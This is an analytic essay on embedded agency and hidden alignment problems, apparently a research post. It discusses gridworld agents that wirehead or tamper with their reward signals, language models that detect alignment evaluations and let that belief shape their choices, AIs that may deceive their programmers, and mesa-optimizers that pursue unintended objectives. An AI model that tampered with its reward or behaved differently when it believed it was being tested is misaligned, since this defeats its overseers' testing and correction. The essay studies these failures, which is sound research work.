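The philosophers were mostly arguing about whether a deliberator has probabilities for her own options and whether they are useful. The five-and-ten problem added a particular failure, in which a proof-based agent takes the worse option even though it has no such probabilities. Existing theories of counterfactuals offered little help because, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, most don't cover logically impossible suppositions.

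The wiki entry *5-and-10* notes that whether an algorithm has the problem depends on what it is allowed to deduce about itself. A designer who sides with Spohn and Levi could therefore forbid an embedded agent from drawing conclusions about its current choice. But the agent's choice is part of its world, and other facts the agent needs to know, such as what a copy of it will do, may depend on that choice. The ban would have to cover those facts too, or the agent could deduce its choice from them.

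## What happens in learning systems that have been built and tested

People take the $10 without a theory of counterfactuals, and evolution built their brains without one. Engineers train programs to play games and write software without solving any of the four problems. If trial and error can produce agents that cope with these problems, the problems may matter only to theorists.

Demski and Garrabrant accept much of this. They write that they are not imagining real systems that are "bad at counterfactuals" or "bad at world-modeling", and certainly not AI systems written in formal logic. In most cases they do not directly link a research problem to a particular failure. They claim that researchers have the wrong basic concepts of agency, because those concepts stop working once the agent is part of its environment. They think developers who still relied on these concepts while building powerful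 systems would be in a bad position, and they doubt that ordinary work on AI capabilities will correct the concepts.

They concede in a footnote that evolution produced human brains by brute-force search, without understanding anything, but they hope developers won't have to depend on this method. A search for whatever works can produce a system that runs its own search for something else. Evolution selected for reproduction, yet the organisms it produced want all sorts of things, and some have come to understand evolution and manipulate it.

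Testing is a weak safeguard against this. As a simplified case, suppose you need a program that only ever prints 1, because a single 0 would be a catastrophe, and you can watch the program run but can't understand its code. Some programs print 1 for a very long time and then print 0. To be certain from watching a program that it will never print 0, you would have to watch for longer than the longest such wait among programs of its length, and that wait grows faster than any computable function of the length.

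Their reply moves the argument from whether trained agents will choose well to whether anyone can know what the training has produced. That seems a fair answer, but it makes their case hard to test, because an AI system that always takes the $10 is no evidence against it. Experiments can settle narrower questions, such as whether the boundary between agent and environment fails in practice, and whether any of the four formal problems occurs in a trained system. An agent that tampers with its own reward shows that the boundary has failed, but its reasoning may still be sound.

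### Agents that can reach their own machinery

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small simulated worlds for testing reinforcement learning agents. In one, the agent walks toward gold worth 50 points and loses a point with each step. A flask of whisky on the way is worth 5 points. Drinking it raises the agent's exploration rate to 0.9, so from then on nine moves in ten are random and the agent takes much longer to reach the gold.

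Whether an agent learns to avoid the whisky depends on how it estimates the value of a move. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, adds the immediate reward to the value of the *best* move available next. A Q-learning agent that records the moves its body actually makes therefore values the position after the whisky as if it were going to walk straight to the gold, so it seems to gain 5 points with no downside. SARSA, a similar algorithm, uses the value of the move the agent *actually* makes next. Its estimates include the stumbling, so it can learn that the whisky isn't worth drinking.

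The Q-learning agent makes the same mistake as AIXI with the anvil, and hardened AIXI's remedy also works here. If the agent records the moves it meant to make, it treats the whisky as part of the world that scrambles its commands, and can learn to avoid it.

So this formal problem does occur in an algorithm that people use, but in a mild form. The agent can get drunk thousands of times during training and learn from the results, whereas the anvil would destroy it the first time. The gridworld doesn't test whether an agent could use what it knows about whisky and other drinkers to predict how whisky would affect its own choices, an ability that naturalized induction requires.

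Another gridworld rewards the agent for every tomato that looks watered. One square changes the agent's observations so that all the tomatoes look watered, and the agent gets the most reward by standing there. Leike, Martic and colleagues ran two deep reinforcement learning agents, A2C and Rainbow, on their gridworlds, and neither solved them satisfactorily.

Tampering of this kind is called *wireheading*, after experiments in which rats with electrodes in the pleasure centers of their brains stimulated themselves compulsively instead of seeking food. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats it as a special case of reward hacking, which means exploiting any loophole in the reward. A better-written reward function can close a loophole, but it doesn't help if the agent can overwrite the result. To prevent wireheading, the design has to keep the reward signal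 permanently out of the agent's control.

*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of AIXI-like agents, contains one of the purest examples of wireheading. One tile in a gridworld lets the agent modify its sensors so that it reads every later reward as roughly 10^16. Going to that tile is "almost by definition" the most rational thing for a reward maximizer to do.

I don't think this is a failure of embedded reasoning, because an ordinary dualistic agent can find the tile. To that agent, the tile is a place where rewards are very high, and it can plan a route there without any hypothesis about its own circuits. The mistake belongs to the designers, who meant to keep the reward out of the agent's reach but left a way to get to it. Dai's 2002 comparison with drug users already covered this case. It isn't an ontological crisis either, because the agent's goal means exactly what it meant before.

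Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, use the same platform to study agents between the two extremes. They start from the fully dualistic AIXI, define a range of agents with more and more of their internal parts exposed to the environment, and show in simulation how such agents can exploit this access. They call an embedded agent vulnerable to wireheading if it chooses to behave differently from a dualistic agent that can't reach its own parts. This is a neat way to measure how much a broken boundary matters, but it takes the dualistic agent's behavior as the standard, so it can't reveal mistakes that the dualistic agent also makes.

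*REALab* (2020), by Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, drops the assumption that feedback is secure. In the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning, the agent receives the true reward by definition, so nothing in the world can corrupt it. In REALab's simulated world, feedback passes through physical blocks that the agent can push like any other object. An agent that maximizes the recorded feedback therefore has a reason to push the blocks instead of doing its task. The researchers intended the platform as a kind of unit test for whether a given design gives an agent an incentive to tamper.

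### When the environment responds to the policy

The evidence on action counterfactuals is better, and it comes from Newcomb's problem. You can take a closed box, or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it expected you to take only that one, and otherwise left it empty. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, since people who do so usually get the $1 million. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, since the contents of the closed box are already fixed.

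*Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) tested SARSA and two other simple learning algorithms on a Prisoner's Dilemma and on a version of the problem in which a robot decides whether to make a repair. In both, the agents learned to take the action with the highest expected utility.

In Newcomb's problem, the action with the highest expected utility for a learner depends on what the predictor knows. If the predictor foresees every action, including the random ones, then taking one box always earns $1 million and taking both always earns $1,000, so a learner that averages its rewards will take one box.

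Now suppose that the predictor knows only the agent's policy, meaning its probability of taking one box, and fills the closed box with the same probability. An agent that takes one box 90 percent of the time finds the closed box full 90 percent of the time, whatever it does in a given round. Taking one box earns $900,000 on average, and taking both earns $901,000. Taking both earns $1,000 more under any other policy too, so the agent drifts toward taking both. As it does, the closed box is full less often, and the agent ends up with little more than $1,000 a round when it could have had $1,000,000.

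*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) proves that this is general. The paper studies *value-based* agents, which estimate each action's value and favor actions with high estimates, as Q-learning and SARSA do. A policy is *ratifiable* if it chooses only actions that are best given that the agent has that policy. Always taking one box isn't ratifiable, because an agent with that policy would gain $1,000 by taking both. The paper shows that a value-based agent can't converge to a policy that isn't ratifiable, however profitable the policy is.

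A ratifiable policy may have to be random. For example, you might hide in one of two rooms from someone who searches each room exactly as often as you use it. If you always hide in one room, the other is the safe one, so the only ratifiable policy is to choose each room at random half the time. Bell and colleagues prove that a ratifiable policy always exists in their setting, but that in some environments the agent normally can't converge to it, and its behavior never settles.

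The same failure occurs in Garrabrant's version of the two bills, where the exploring agent learns to take $10 and misses $105. That example used a logical inductor, which nobody uses to control robots, but the theorem covers algorithms that engineers use every day. I therefore think this is the clearest case of one of the four problems carrying over to real learning systems.

The theorem has two limitations. First, it doesn't demonstrate a spurious counterfactual, because the agent tries both actions and correctly estimates the value of each given its policy. If the agent makes a mistake, it is comparing the actions by their value under its present policy, and a causal decision theorist would deny that this is a mistake. Second, the theorem doesn't show how many real environments respond to an agent's policy rather than its actions.

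*Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) deliberately builds environments that simulate the agent and respond to what it *would* do in situations that never arise. For example, an environment could reward an agent for acting as it would have acted if all its earlier rewards had been zero. Alexander and colleagues argue that an agent must reflect on itself to do well on average across many such environments, so its average score can serve as a measure of self-reflection. Orseau and Ring had complained that the dualistic framework couldn't express an environment that depends on the agent's code. These environments do depend on it, and researchers can run agents in them and score the results.

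The natural fix is to evaluate whole policies instead of single actions. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites the results of Bell and colleagues as a reason to do so, and builds a small infra-Bayesian agent for Newcomb-like problems and for choices between slot machines. The agent implements part of Kosoy and Appel's theory but is far from a full implementation.

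### Language models facing their own kind

Language models are a different case because their training text includes discussions of these problems. DTBench, a test written mostly by Caspar Oesterheld, has 407 multiple-choice questions with objectively correct answers. The questions cover situations in which someone faithfully predicts a model's behavior, or in which the model deals with copies or near copies of itself. Guessing scores 40 percent, according to the research group Epoch AI. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gets 98 percent right.

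So the best models can reason about Newcomb-like problems very well, as Demski and Garrabrant's disclaimer would lead one to expect. But the score doesn't measure how well a model can predict *itself*, because each question supplies a prediction and the model only has to work out what follows from it. No prediction the model makes is checked against its own behavior.

Another 130 questions in DTBench have no agreed answer and instead measure attitudes, such as whether a model favors taking one box or two. When testing Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic found that greater capability was associated with attitudes more favorable to evidential decision theory. This is evidence about what capable models tend to endorse, but it doesn't settle the dispute between decision theories.

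In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine language models play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. They told each model how similar the other player was to it, from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10, and collected ten decisions at each level. When they didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

Six of the nine models always defected at 0 percent similarity and always cooperated at 100 percent, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 percent. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. It tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker whom it couldn't influence, as a causal decision theorist would. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate rose to 70 percent at 80 percent similarity, then fell back to zero. It is hard to think of a decision theory that recommends cooperating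 with a fairly similar player and defecting against an exact copy.

In their written reasoning, many of the models treat the similarity score as the probability that the other player makes the same choice. They then have to assume what the other player does otherwise, a question that the formal work left open. Most often they assume that it defects, and occasionally that it does the opposite of whatever they do. With the payoffs from the twin Prisoner's Dilemma (2 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 3 for a lone defector while the other player gets 0), the first assumption favors cooperation above a similarity of 50 percent and the second only above 75 percent. Meulemans and colleagues make the same kind of choice between conditional completions. The description of the game doesn't determine the answer in either case.

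The beliefs behind the cooperation seem poorly founded. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to similarity scores that were random noise. Gemini, Grok and Qwen models cooperated to some extent after learning only that a score existed but was unavailable. Some models cooperated much less when the same comparison was described as a measure of difference. When models read another model's reasoning and judged the similarity for themselves, they systematically rated it as high. Kundu and colleagues found that this made cooperation more consistent. It may also make cooperation less justified, since a model that cooperates with a player who only seems similar risks scoring 0.

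Further training might not preserve the cooperation either. Suppose a developer trains a model on this game against copies of itself and reinforces the attempts that score above average. In a batch where half the attempts cooperate, cooperators get 1 on average and defectors get 2. Training favors defection in every mixed batch, until all the copies defect and get 1 each instead of the 2 they would get if they all cooperated. This happens even though the copies remain just as similar, because the training signal compares single actions while holding everyone else's behavior fixed, much as a value-based learner does in Newcomb's problem.

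### Models that suspect a test

People who test a model also rely on a separation between themselves and the model. They supply its inputs from outside and hope it behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines models before their release, tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

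Anthropic's audit examined the model's internal states as well as its words, and scored how far a belief that it was being tested shaped a substantive choice. The online writer cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43 percent of the model's transcripts reached the level where the belief was connected to a concrete choice, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the belief changed the model's behavior.

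These figures are good evidence that information about the test leaks across the boundary between tester and model, but not evidence of any of the four formal problems. AIXI could also find evidence that a laboratory produces its percepts, because one of its hypotheses is a program that simulates a laboratory. If anything, a model that tries to work out what situation it is in has started on the problem of naturalized induction.

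If a model can detect when it is being tested, its testers may learn only how it behaves in tests. They have a similar problem to an agent that can predict its own forced exploration, which may learn only what happens when it is forced to explore.

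## From problems missed in the past to problems still missed

The assumption that a model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere was fairly safe for early systems, so people had little reason to examine it. AIXI's assumptions looked safe too. An argument from its history to the present would go like this:

1. Researchers overlooked several serious problems while they used a standard model of an ideal agent.
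2. An assumption of that model explains why.
3. The models they use now rest on other assumptions of the same kind.
4. Assumptions still escape notice in the way they did before.
5. Present models therefore probably hide further problems.

Alignment researchers seldom spell the argument out, but some of their reasoning comes close to it. Dewey (2017) tried to state the best case for the theoretical research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*. At the time, Dewey led work on technical AI safety at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. On this account, designers who lack a satisfying description of how an AI system should reason will probably make many mistakes, and even a minor mistake could be catastrophic in a powerful system. The case relies on the value of understanding as a protection against "unknown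 unknown" problems, rather than on any particular failure.

In *Deep Deceptiveness*, Soares (2023) points to a class of alignment problem that he thinks is "largely unrecognized" in the published plans of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic.

MIRI's own researchers put less weight on unknown problems than Dewey did. They say they use the kinds of failure they can already foresee to guide their choice of research. Others in the field expect unknown problems to be mostly variations on the worst known ones. If so, working on concrete failures is also the best preparation for surprises.

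### One mistake or four

Premise 1 is less certain than it looks. Critics and researchers in neighboring fields saw parts of these problems early, so only some researchers overlooked them. It is also an open question whether the problems are serious. Dewey agreed with most of MIRI's complaints about AIXI, the Solomonoff prior and causal decision theory as descriptions of good reasoning, but had found no case in which anyone used a complete set of axioms for an AI system to predict, explain or fix a fault in it.

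Dewey estimated about a 20 percent chance that mature theory of this kind would significantly help people build aligned systems if they did little other alignment research, and about 10 percent after allowing for other research. Bell and colleagues' 2021 theorem about Newcomb's problem partly answers this doubt, because it uses theory to predict how widely used learning algorithms will behave.

Premise 2 raises the question of how many discoveries there were. Demski and Garrabrant call the complications of embedded agency "very entangled" and treat all their problems as pieces of one concept. For example, an agent can improve itself only because it consists of parts, but having parts also makes its choices hard to reason about, since it may have to imagine those parts in impossible arrangements. If the problems are all pieces of one concept, missing them may have been a single mistake, and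 finding them a single discovery.

The first two premises are therefore in tension. If the separation of agent and environment hid all four problems, the explanation is simple, but there is only one episode to generalize from. If different assumptions hid different problems, as the cases of goals and self-trust suggest, there are more episodes, but no single assumption explains them all, and premise 2 becomes a weaker claim about convenient assumptions in general.

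### A toy calculation

Pierre-Simon Laplace's *rule of succession* shows how much depends on this choice. Suppose that an event has a fixed but unknown chance of happening in each trial, and that at the start every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After *s* successes in *n* trials, the chance of a success in the next trial is:

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

Here, a trial is a case where researchers relax a modeling assumption, and a success is a trial that reveals a hidden problem. The last column of the table extends the rule to the next five assumptions (an arbitrary number), because the conclusion requires only one of them to hide a problem.

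| Way of counting | Successes | Chance for the next assumption | Chance for at least one of the next five |
|---|---|---|---|
| No record at all | 0 in 0 | 1/2 | 83% |
| The four problems are one discovery | 1 in 1 | 2/3 | 95% |
| Each problem had its own assumption | 4 in 4 | 5/6 | 99.6% |
| One discovery and 5 assumptions that hid nothing | 1 in 6 | 1/4 | 68% |
| One discovery and 19 assumptions that hid nothing | 1 in 20 | 1/11 | 35% |

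If one of six past assumptions hid a problem, the chance that none of the next five does is 6/8 × 7/9 × 8/10 × 9/11 × 10/12, or about 32 percent. Each factor after the first applies the rule again, with one more assumption that hid nothing added to the record.

With no record (the top row), the rule already gives each assumption even odds of hiding a problem, because it starts by treating a high rate of hidden problems as just as likely as a low one. A record of one in six therefore lowers those odds. The 68 percent comes mainly from that starting point and the number of assumptions left to test, and very little from the history of AIXI.

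Nobody knows whether relaxing an assumption reveals a problem closer to every time or one time in twenty, because nobody records the cases where it reveals none. Researchers have little reason to write a paper about a change to a model that made no difference. AIXI's prior handles noisy environments without any change, so relaxing the assumption of a deterministic world revealed no problem. Hutter's version of AIXI with limited computing time did not reveal any of the four problems either. Researchers also have no agreed way to divide a model into separate assumptions. "The agent has fixed channels" could count as one assumption or as two, one about actions and one about percepts.

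The trials are also not a random sample, because researchers tend to relax the assumptions that already bother them. The remaining assumptions may be safer than the relaxed ones, or they may just be harder to notice.

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky makes a similar estimate from a single case. He argues that many alignment problems of superintelligent AI will not appear in systems too weak to be dangerous. One is that an AI may change its outward behavior to deceive its programmers. If we know nothing about when this problem appears relative to the others, we should guess that it comes in the middle, so about half of them will first appear after it.

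Yudkowsky offers this as a guess from ignorance, and it depends on the choice of landmark. Simple agents could already tamper with their rewards in gridworlds, and if reward tampering were the landmark, the same reasoning would put half of the problems after it. The two guesses agree only if hardly any problems first appear between the two landmarks. Yudkowsky's problems are also hidden for a different reason, which is that present systems are too weak to show them, whatever model researchers use.

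### Counting kinds that nobody has seen

Statisticians have a better method for estimating what a search has missed. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The *Good-Turing estimate* gives the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. It equals the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of observations.

Suppose a naturalist has caught 100 butterflies, and 12 of them are the only ones of their species in the collection. The chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is then about 12 percent. If you remove one butterfly from the collection at random, there is a 12 percent chance that its species doesn't appear among the other 99. The next butterfly is in much the same position as the one you removed, so its chance of being new is about the same.

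For hidden problems, each discovery of a problem would count as an observation. If people discovered each of the four problems exactly once, the estimated chance that the next discovery is a new problem is 4/4, or certainty. But several people reached parts of the same problems separately. Yudkowsky, for example, described the self-trust problem in 2004, years before the formal work on it. If each problem counts as two discoveries, none has turned up exactly once, and the estimate is 0/8, which would make a new problem impossible. The estimate therefore depends on how we count the discoveries.

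The method needs many observations that don't influence one another. Here we have only a handful, and the people who made them often read and answered each other's work. Even a reliable estimate would give only the chance that the next discovery is new, not how many problems remain or how much they matter.

### Optimizers that nobody intended

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) describe a good candidate for another example, one where a different assumption was to blame. They call a system an *optimizer* if it searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because its designer did the searching, not the cap itself.

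Training a neural network is also a search for network settings that score well on an objective the programmers chose. The resulting network may run no search of its own, like the bottle cap, or it may run one. Hubinger and colleagues call a network that does a *mesa-optimizer*, where "mesa" is a Greek-derived opposite of "meta".

Training, rather than a programmer, selects a mesa-optimizer's objective, and it favors any objective that produces good scores in the training environment. Suppose programmers reward an agent for reaching doors in mazes where the doors are the only red objects. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things will score equally well. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, the second agent will skillfully navigate to the red objects instead of the doors. Hubinger and colleagues use *inner alignment* for the problem of matching the mesa-optimizer's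 objective to the training objective, and *outer alignment* for the problem of matching the training objective to what the programmers want.

The usual picture of a learning agent treats it as a single thing with a single objective, which leaves no room for the inner problem. Demski and Garrabrant write that Alexei, the video game player, can regard himself as an "unchanging indivisible atom" and need not think about any subroutines he runs. But the agent in the maze can be an ordinary dualistic agent with fixed channels. As premise 3 would lead one to expect, the inner problem was hidden by treating the agent as a single thing, rather than by separating the agent from its environment.

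That simplification treats the theory's "learning agent" as one thing, although it combines a training process with what that process produces. Hubinger and colleagues warn that a mesa-optimizer is the network itself, running a certain kind of algorithm, not a smaller agent inside it.

If this counts as a second discovery in two cases, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 3/4 for the next case. But this case is not independent of the others, because Garrabrant co-wrote both papers and MIRI supported the work on learned optimization. Demski and Garrabrant also include unintended optimizers in their survey of embedded agency, under the heading "subsystem alignment". The idea predates both papers, as earlier discussions of humans and evolution had used the term "optimization daemons" for something similar. The case is therefore better evidence that a second assumption can hide a problem than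 that a second group of people would find it.

### The same argument about science

Philosophers of science have debated this form of inference for two decades. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), Kyle Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that the evidence they had supported about as well as the theories they accepted. For example, physicists who accepted Newton's mechanics had not thought of general relativity, although it fit nearly everything they had observed. Stanford infers that scientists today are probably in the same position, and he calls this the *problem of unconceived alternatives*. Votsis summarizes the argument in a review of the book.

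The problem matters because scientists often reason by elimination, accepting a theory after they have ruled out its rivals. Konstantinou (2022), in a seminar handout on the book, traces the worry to the physicist Pierre Duhem, who asked, "Shall we ever dare to assert that no other hypothesis is imaginable?" Elimination is reliable only if the list of rivals includes all the likely ones. A designer reasons the same way when they check an AI system for every known kind of failure, find none and call it safe.

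Muntean (2025) stresses that Stanford's argument concerns what scientists can conceive, whereas the standard argument that evidence fails to settle which theory is true concerns the theories themselves. This helps the argument about hidden problems, because although today's systems may have little in common with AIXI, the people who study them may think in much the same way as the people who studied AIXI.

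The critics disagree about what is new in the argument. Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don't know can't hurt you*, analyzes it as a combination of two older arguments. One is that the evidence can fit several theories. The other is the *pessimistic induction*, which holds that since many successful theories of the past turned out to be false, present ones probably will too. Chakravartty calls the new argument a "red herring". Magnus (2009) replies that, unlike the pessimistic induction, it explains why science falls short when it does, although Magnus thinks this supports doubt only about some theories.

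Premise 2 has the same role in the argument about AI. Laplace's rule uses only the number of past failures, whereas an explanation of those failures indicates which present models are at risk. The weaker premise 2 is, the more the argument depends on the number of failures alone.

In *A Historically Informed Modus Ponens Against Scientific Realism*, Lyons calls Stanford's historical argument "doubly inductive" and concludes that the argument, as it stands, does not threaten belief in our best theories. The argument about hidden problems also generalizes twice, from a few assumptions of one model to modeling assumptions in general, and from past researchers to present ones.

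Mizrahi argues that anyone who accepts Stanford's induction cannot believe its conclusion. If past failures to think of alternatives count against present theories, past failures to think of objections should count against present philosophical arguments, including Stanford's. This objection seems less damaging to the argument about AI, because its conclusion is only that hidden problems are likely, and it can allow for some hidden objections too.

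Ruhmkorff raises a more serious difficulty in *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*. In each of Stanford's cases, we know an alternative existed because somebody later thought of it. The cases therefore show at most that people are bad at noticing alternatives that exist, not that there are any to notice now. Similarly, the four problems are on the list because somebody found them, so they don't show that other problems are still being missed.

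A short calculation shows how far this objection reaches. Let *p* be the chance, before anyone searches, that a model hides a serious problem, and let *d* be the chance that a search would have found it if it was there. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the model hides a problem becomes:

$$\frac{p\,(1-d)}{p\,(1-d)+(1-p)}$$

Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a model has a hidden problem. If a search has a 90 percent chance of finding such a problem when it exists, an unsuccessful search lowers the chance of a hidden problem to about 9 percent. If the search has only a 20 percent chance of finding it, the chance of a hidden problem falls only to about 44 percent. The history of AIXI is mainly evidence that the chance of finding an existing problem can be low, so it is a good reason not to feel reassured when nobody knows of a problem in a present model. But an unsuccessful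 search can never make a hidden problem more likely than it seemed before the search, and a few problems in one model are weak evidence about how likely other models are to have them.

Ruhmkorff thinks that evidence against unconceived alternatives may eventually accumulate, and that until then people may reasonably differ in how optimistic they are about their best theories. In *Stanford's Unconceived Alternatives from the Perspective of Epistemic Obligations*, Sample suggests drawing a conclusion about scientists' duties instead. On this approach, the possibility of an alternative that nobody has thought of raises the question of how hard scientists should look for one, whether or not it makes their theories doubtful.

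### Has the search improved?

The value of *d* may have changed since AIXI appeared. Dellsén argues in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals* that the likelihood of an undiscovered rival depends on social and historical facts, such as how a scientific community is organized and how long it has had a theory. Premise 4 holds only if these conditions are no better for present models than they were for AIXI.

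There may be few new problems left to find. One sign of this is that Demski and Garrabrant describe their list as "largely a refactoring" of an earlier agenda by Soares and Fallenstein. That paper, the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, already called for agents that behave as intended "even in situations never envisioned by the programmers". Later work had mostly reorganized known problems instead of adding new ones.

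When two searches find mostly the same problems, that can be good evidence that few remain. Suppose one proofreader finds 20 errors in a book and another finds 15, of which 12 are the same. The second proofreader caught 12 of the first one's 20 errors, or 60 percent. If the second proofreader also caught 60 percent of all the errors, the book has 25. Together, the two have found 23, so about two are left. But this estimate works only if the proofreaders search independently. If both misspell the same word, neither will report that error, even if their lists agree closely.

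Demski and Garrabrant say the two agendas overlap because both came from asking which aspects of real-world optimization seemed most confusing. The agendas also came from the same institute, so their agreement is weak evidence that the list is complete. A list from people with different assumptions would be a better check. *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work* quotes a similar argument in MIRI's favor, that its research is useful partly because it relies on assumptions other groups are not exploring.

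Another encouraging sign is that theorists found the four problems before any system depended on the answers. According to *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on existential risks from AI, researchers discovered many potential problems in the 2000s, when they began to model AI systems as rational agents. *MIRI's Approach* explains that formal models are useful for this partly because researchers who know probability theory can identify things a system can't learn by looking for places where a prior is zero. Researchers could inspect AIXI for omissions in a similar way because its definition fits on one line.

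This counts against premise 4, but two things limit its force. A list of problems people found in time can't include any they are still missing. And people who study today's language models have no one-line definition to inspect, so they rely much more on testing.

Testers mostly look for problems they already know about. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) sorts safety benchmarks by how well people understand the risks they cover. It counts 33 that address anticipated but poorly understood behavior, and only 5 that address risks described in theory or earlier records but not yet identified in practice. Several embedded agency problems would belong in that second group. Just 2 benchmarks address entirely unforeseen behavior. The review describes ways to look for such behavior, such as having language models write new tests, or putting many agents together to see what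 emerges only when they interact.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses companies' written plans for managing severe risks. One company's framework scores 0 percent for identifying unknown risks because it mentions no procedure for finding new kinds of risk before a model's release. It also leaves misalignment out of its usual process for identifying risks because of the subject's "exploratory nature". The assessors want the company to justify this exclusion better, for example with published research or a review by outside experts.

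## Assumptions that embedded models still make

One way to look for problems that a model hides is to remove one of its assumptions and see whether this raises a question that the assumption had ruled out. Replacing AIXI's reward with a goal about the world raised such a question, but letting the world involve chance did not.

This removal test works only on assumptions that somebody has noticed. It also can't show whether a question matters or whether another field has been studying it for decades, so each question it produces needs a further check.

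Five assumptions in current work seem worth testing. Four are in the framework of Meulemans and colleagues, which is a good place to look because it is meant to put the agent inside the world it predicts. The fifth is that an agent can be judged on its own, which AI developers also often assume when testing.

### Which bits are the actions?

In this framework, a hypothesis is a program that writes a string of bits describing the agent and its environment together. Reading the string as a life history requires first choosing a code word for every possible action and percept. The string then decodes into alternating actions and percepts. A hypothesis can therefore explain why the agent acts as it does, but the encoding fixes in advance which bits are its actions.

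Meulemans and colleagues point out that the agent's predictions depend on the code chosen to represent percepts as bits. Suppose the three possible percepts, red, green and blue, have the code words 0, 10 and 11. A program that writes random bits will then show red half the time. If red and green swap code words, the same program will show red only a quarter of the time. Meulemans and colleagues assume a fixed code for the rest of their work.

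Experience corrects much of the effect of the choice of code. An agent whose prior contains a grain of truth learns to predict its own course correctly under any code. But it gets no such correction for actions it never takes, so the choice of code may have a lasting influence on its predictions about them, much like the choice of programming language for AIXI.

The AI researcher Michael Timothy Bennett has criticized the framework for relying on machinery inherited from AIXI. The criticism seems fair with regard to the prior. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that a Solomonoff prior replaces one arbitrary choice, the agent's starting beliefs, with two others, the reference machine and the encoding of programs.

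One possible reply is that much of the theory doesn't need this machinery. The results about which equilibria embedded agents reach require a grain of truth but no particular prior. The proof that a Solomonoff prior couples an agent's beliefs about itself and its environment holds for any choice of machine and encoding. This is a good answer to the complaint about arbitrary choices, but it doesn't address the division into actions and percepts, which the whole theory uses.

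Without a fixed boundary between learner and world, a learner would have to find out which events are its own actions and perceptions, and the answer could change. Suppose a robot gains the use of a second arm over a network. The framework fixes the set of possible actions from the start, so it can only treat the arm as part of the environment, which the robot operates with its old commands. It has no way to represent the question of when the arm becomes part of the robot. This is essentially the question behind Bensinger's bridge hypotheses, so the assumption hides a known problem.

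### Thinking that costs nothing

People predicting each other often reason a few levels deep ("she expects me to expect her to leave early") and then stop. Meulemans and colleagues suggest that an imperfect predictor, such as a language model, could benefit from doing the same. They stress that this reasoning adds computation but no information, and that their ideal agent, whose predictions are already perfectly Bayesian, would gain nothing from it.

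We therefore can't use the model to study how long an agent should think, and recursive self-improvement remains as unclear in it as Wyeth and Hutter found it for reflective AIXI. Others may notice how long an embedded agent thinks. A negotiator who takes a minute to accept an offer reveals something to the other side, so choosing how long to think is part of the negotiation.

The framework's main results may also not hold without unlimited computation. To have a grain of truth, the ideal agents must consider programs that no computer can run. Meulemans and colleagues expect any practical approximation to violate the grain-of-truth condition and leave open how much of the benefit would remain. They also set aside the case in which the agent or its environment changes the agent's policy and list safe self-modification as an open problem.

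The shared oracle hides one more question, which is how agents without one could arrive at compatible expectations.

*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) gives an example of what can go wrong. Groups of 50 agents, all running on a GPT model, chose between two roads after receiving a routing tip. When the researchers added one sentence warning that others might follow the tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. The average trip rose from 64 minutes to 95. Any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone, whereas in an equilibrium no driver could save time that way. Agents from two other model families shifted in the same direction, though they didn't all settle on one road.

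### One unbroken life

The ideal agent learns from its entire history, which Meulemans and colleagues describe as a single unbroken sequence of interactions. If several agents share a universe, the framework derives a "personal universe" for each one, containing only that agent's actions and percepts, so the theorist always knows whose experiences a history describes.

An operator could pause a program, make 99 copies of it, and restart all 100 programs, with the original in a red room and the copies in green ones. The probability that the program assigns to seeing red when it restarts depends on how it weights the 100 programs. If it weights them equally, the probability is 1 percent. If it favors short descriptions, as a Solomonoff prior does, the probability might be much higher, because "the original" could be easier to specify than "copy number 57".

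The agent can't settle this from experience. The theorem that its predictions approach the truth assumes that one true process produces one history, but here a single history continues in 100 ways, and every program's predictions fit one of them.

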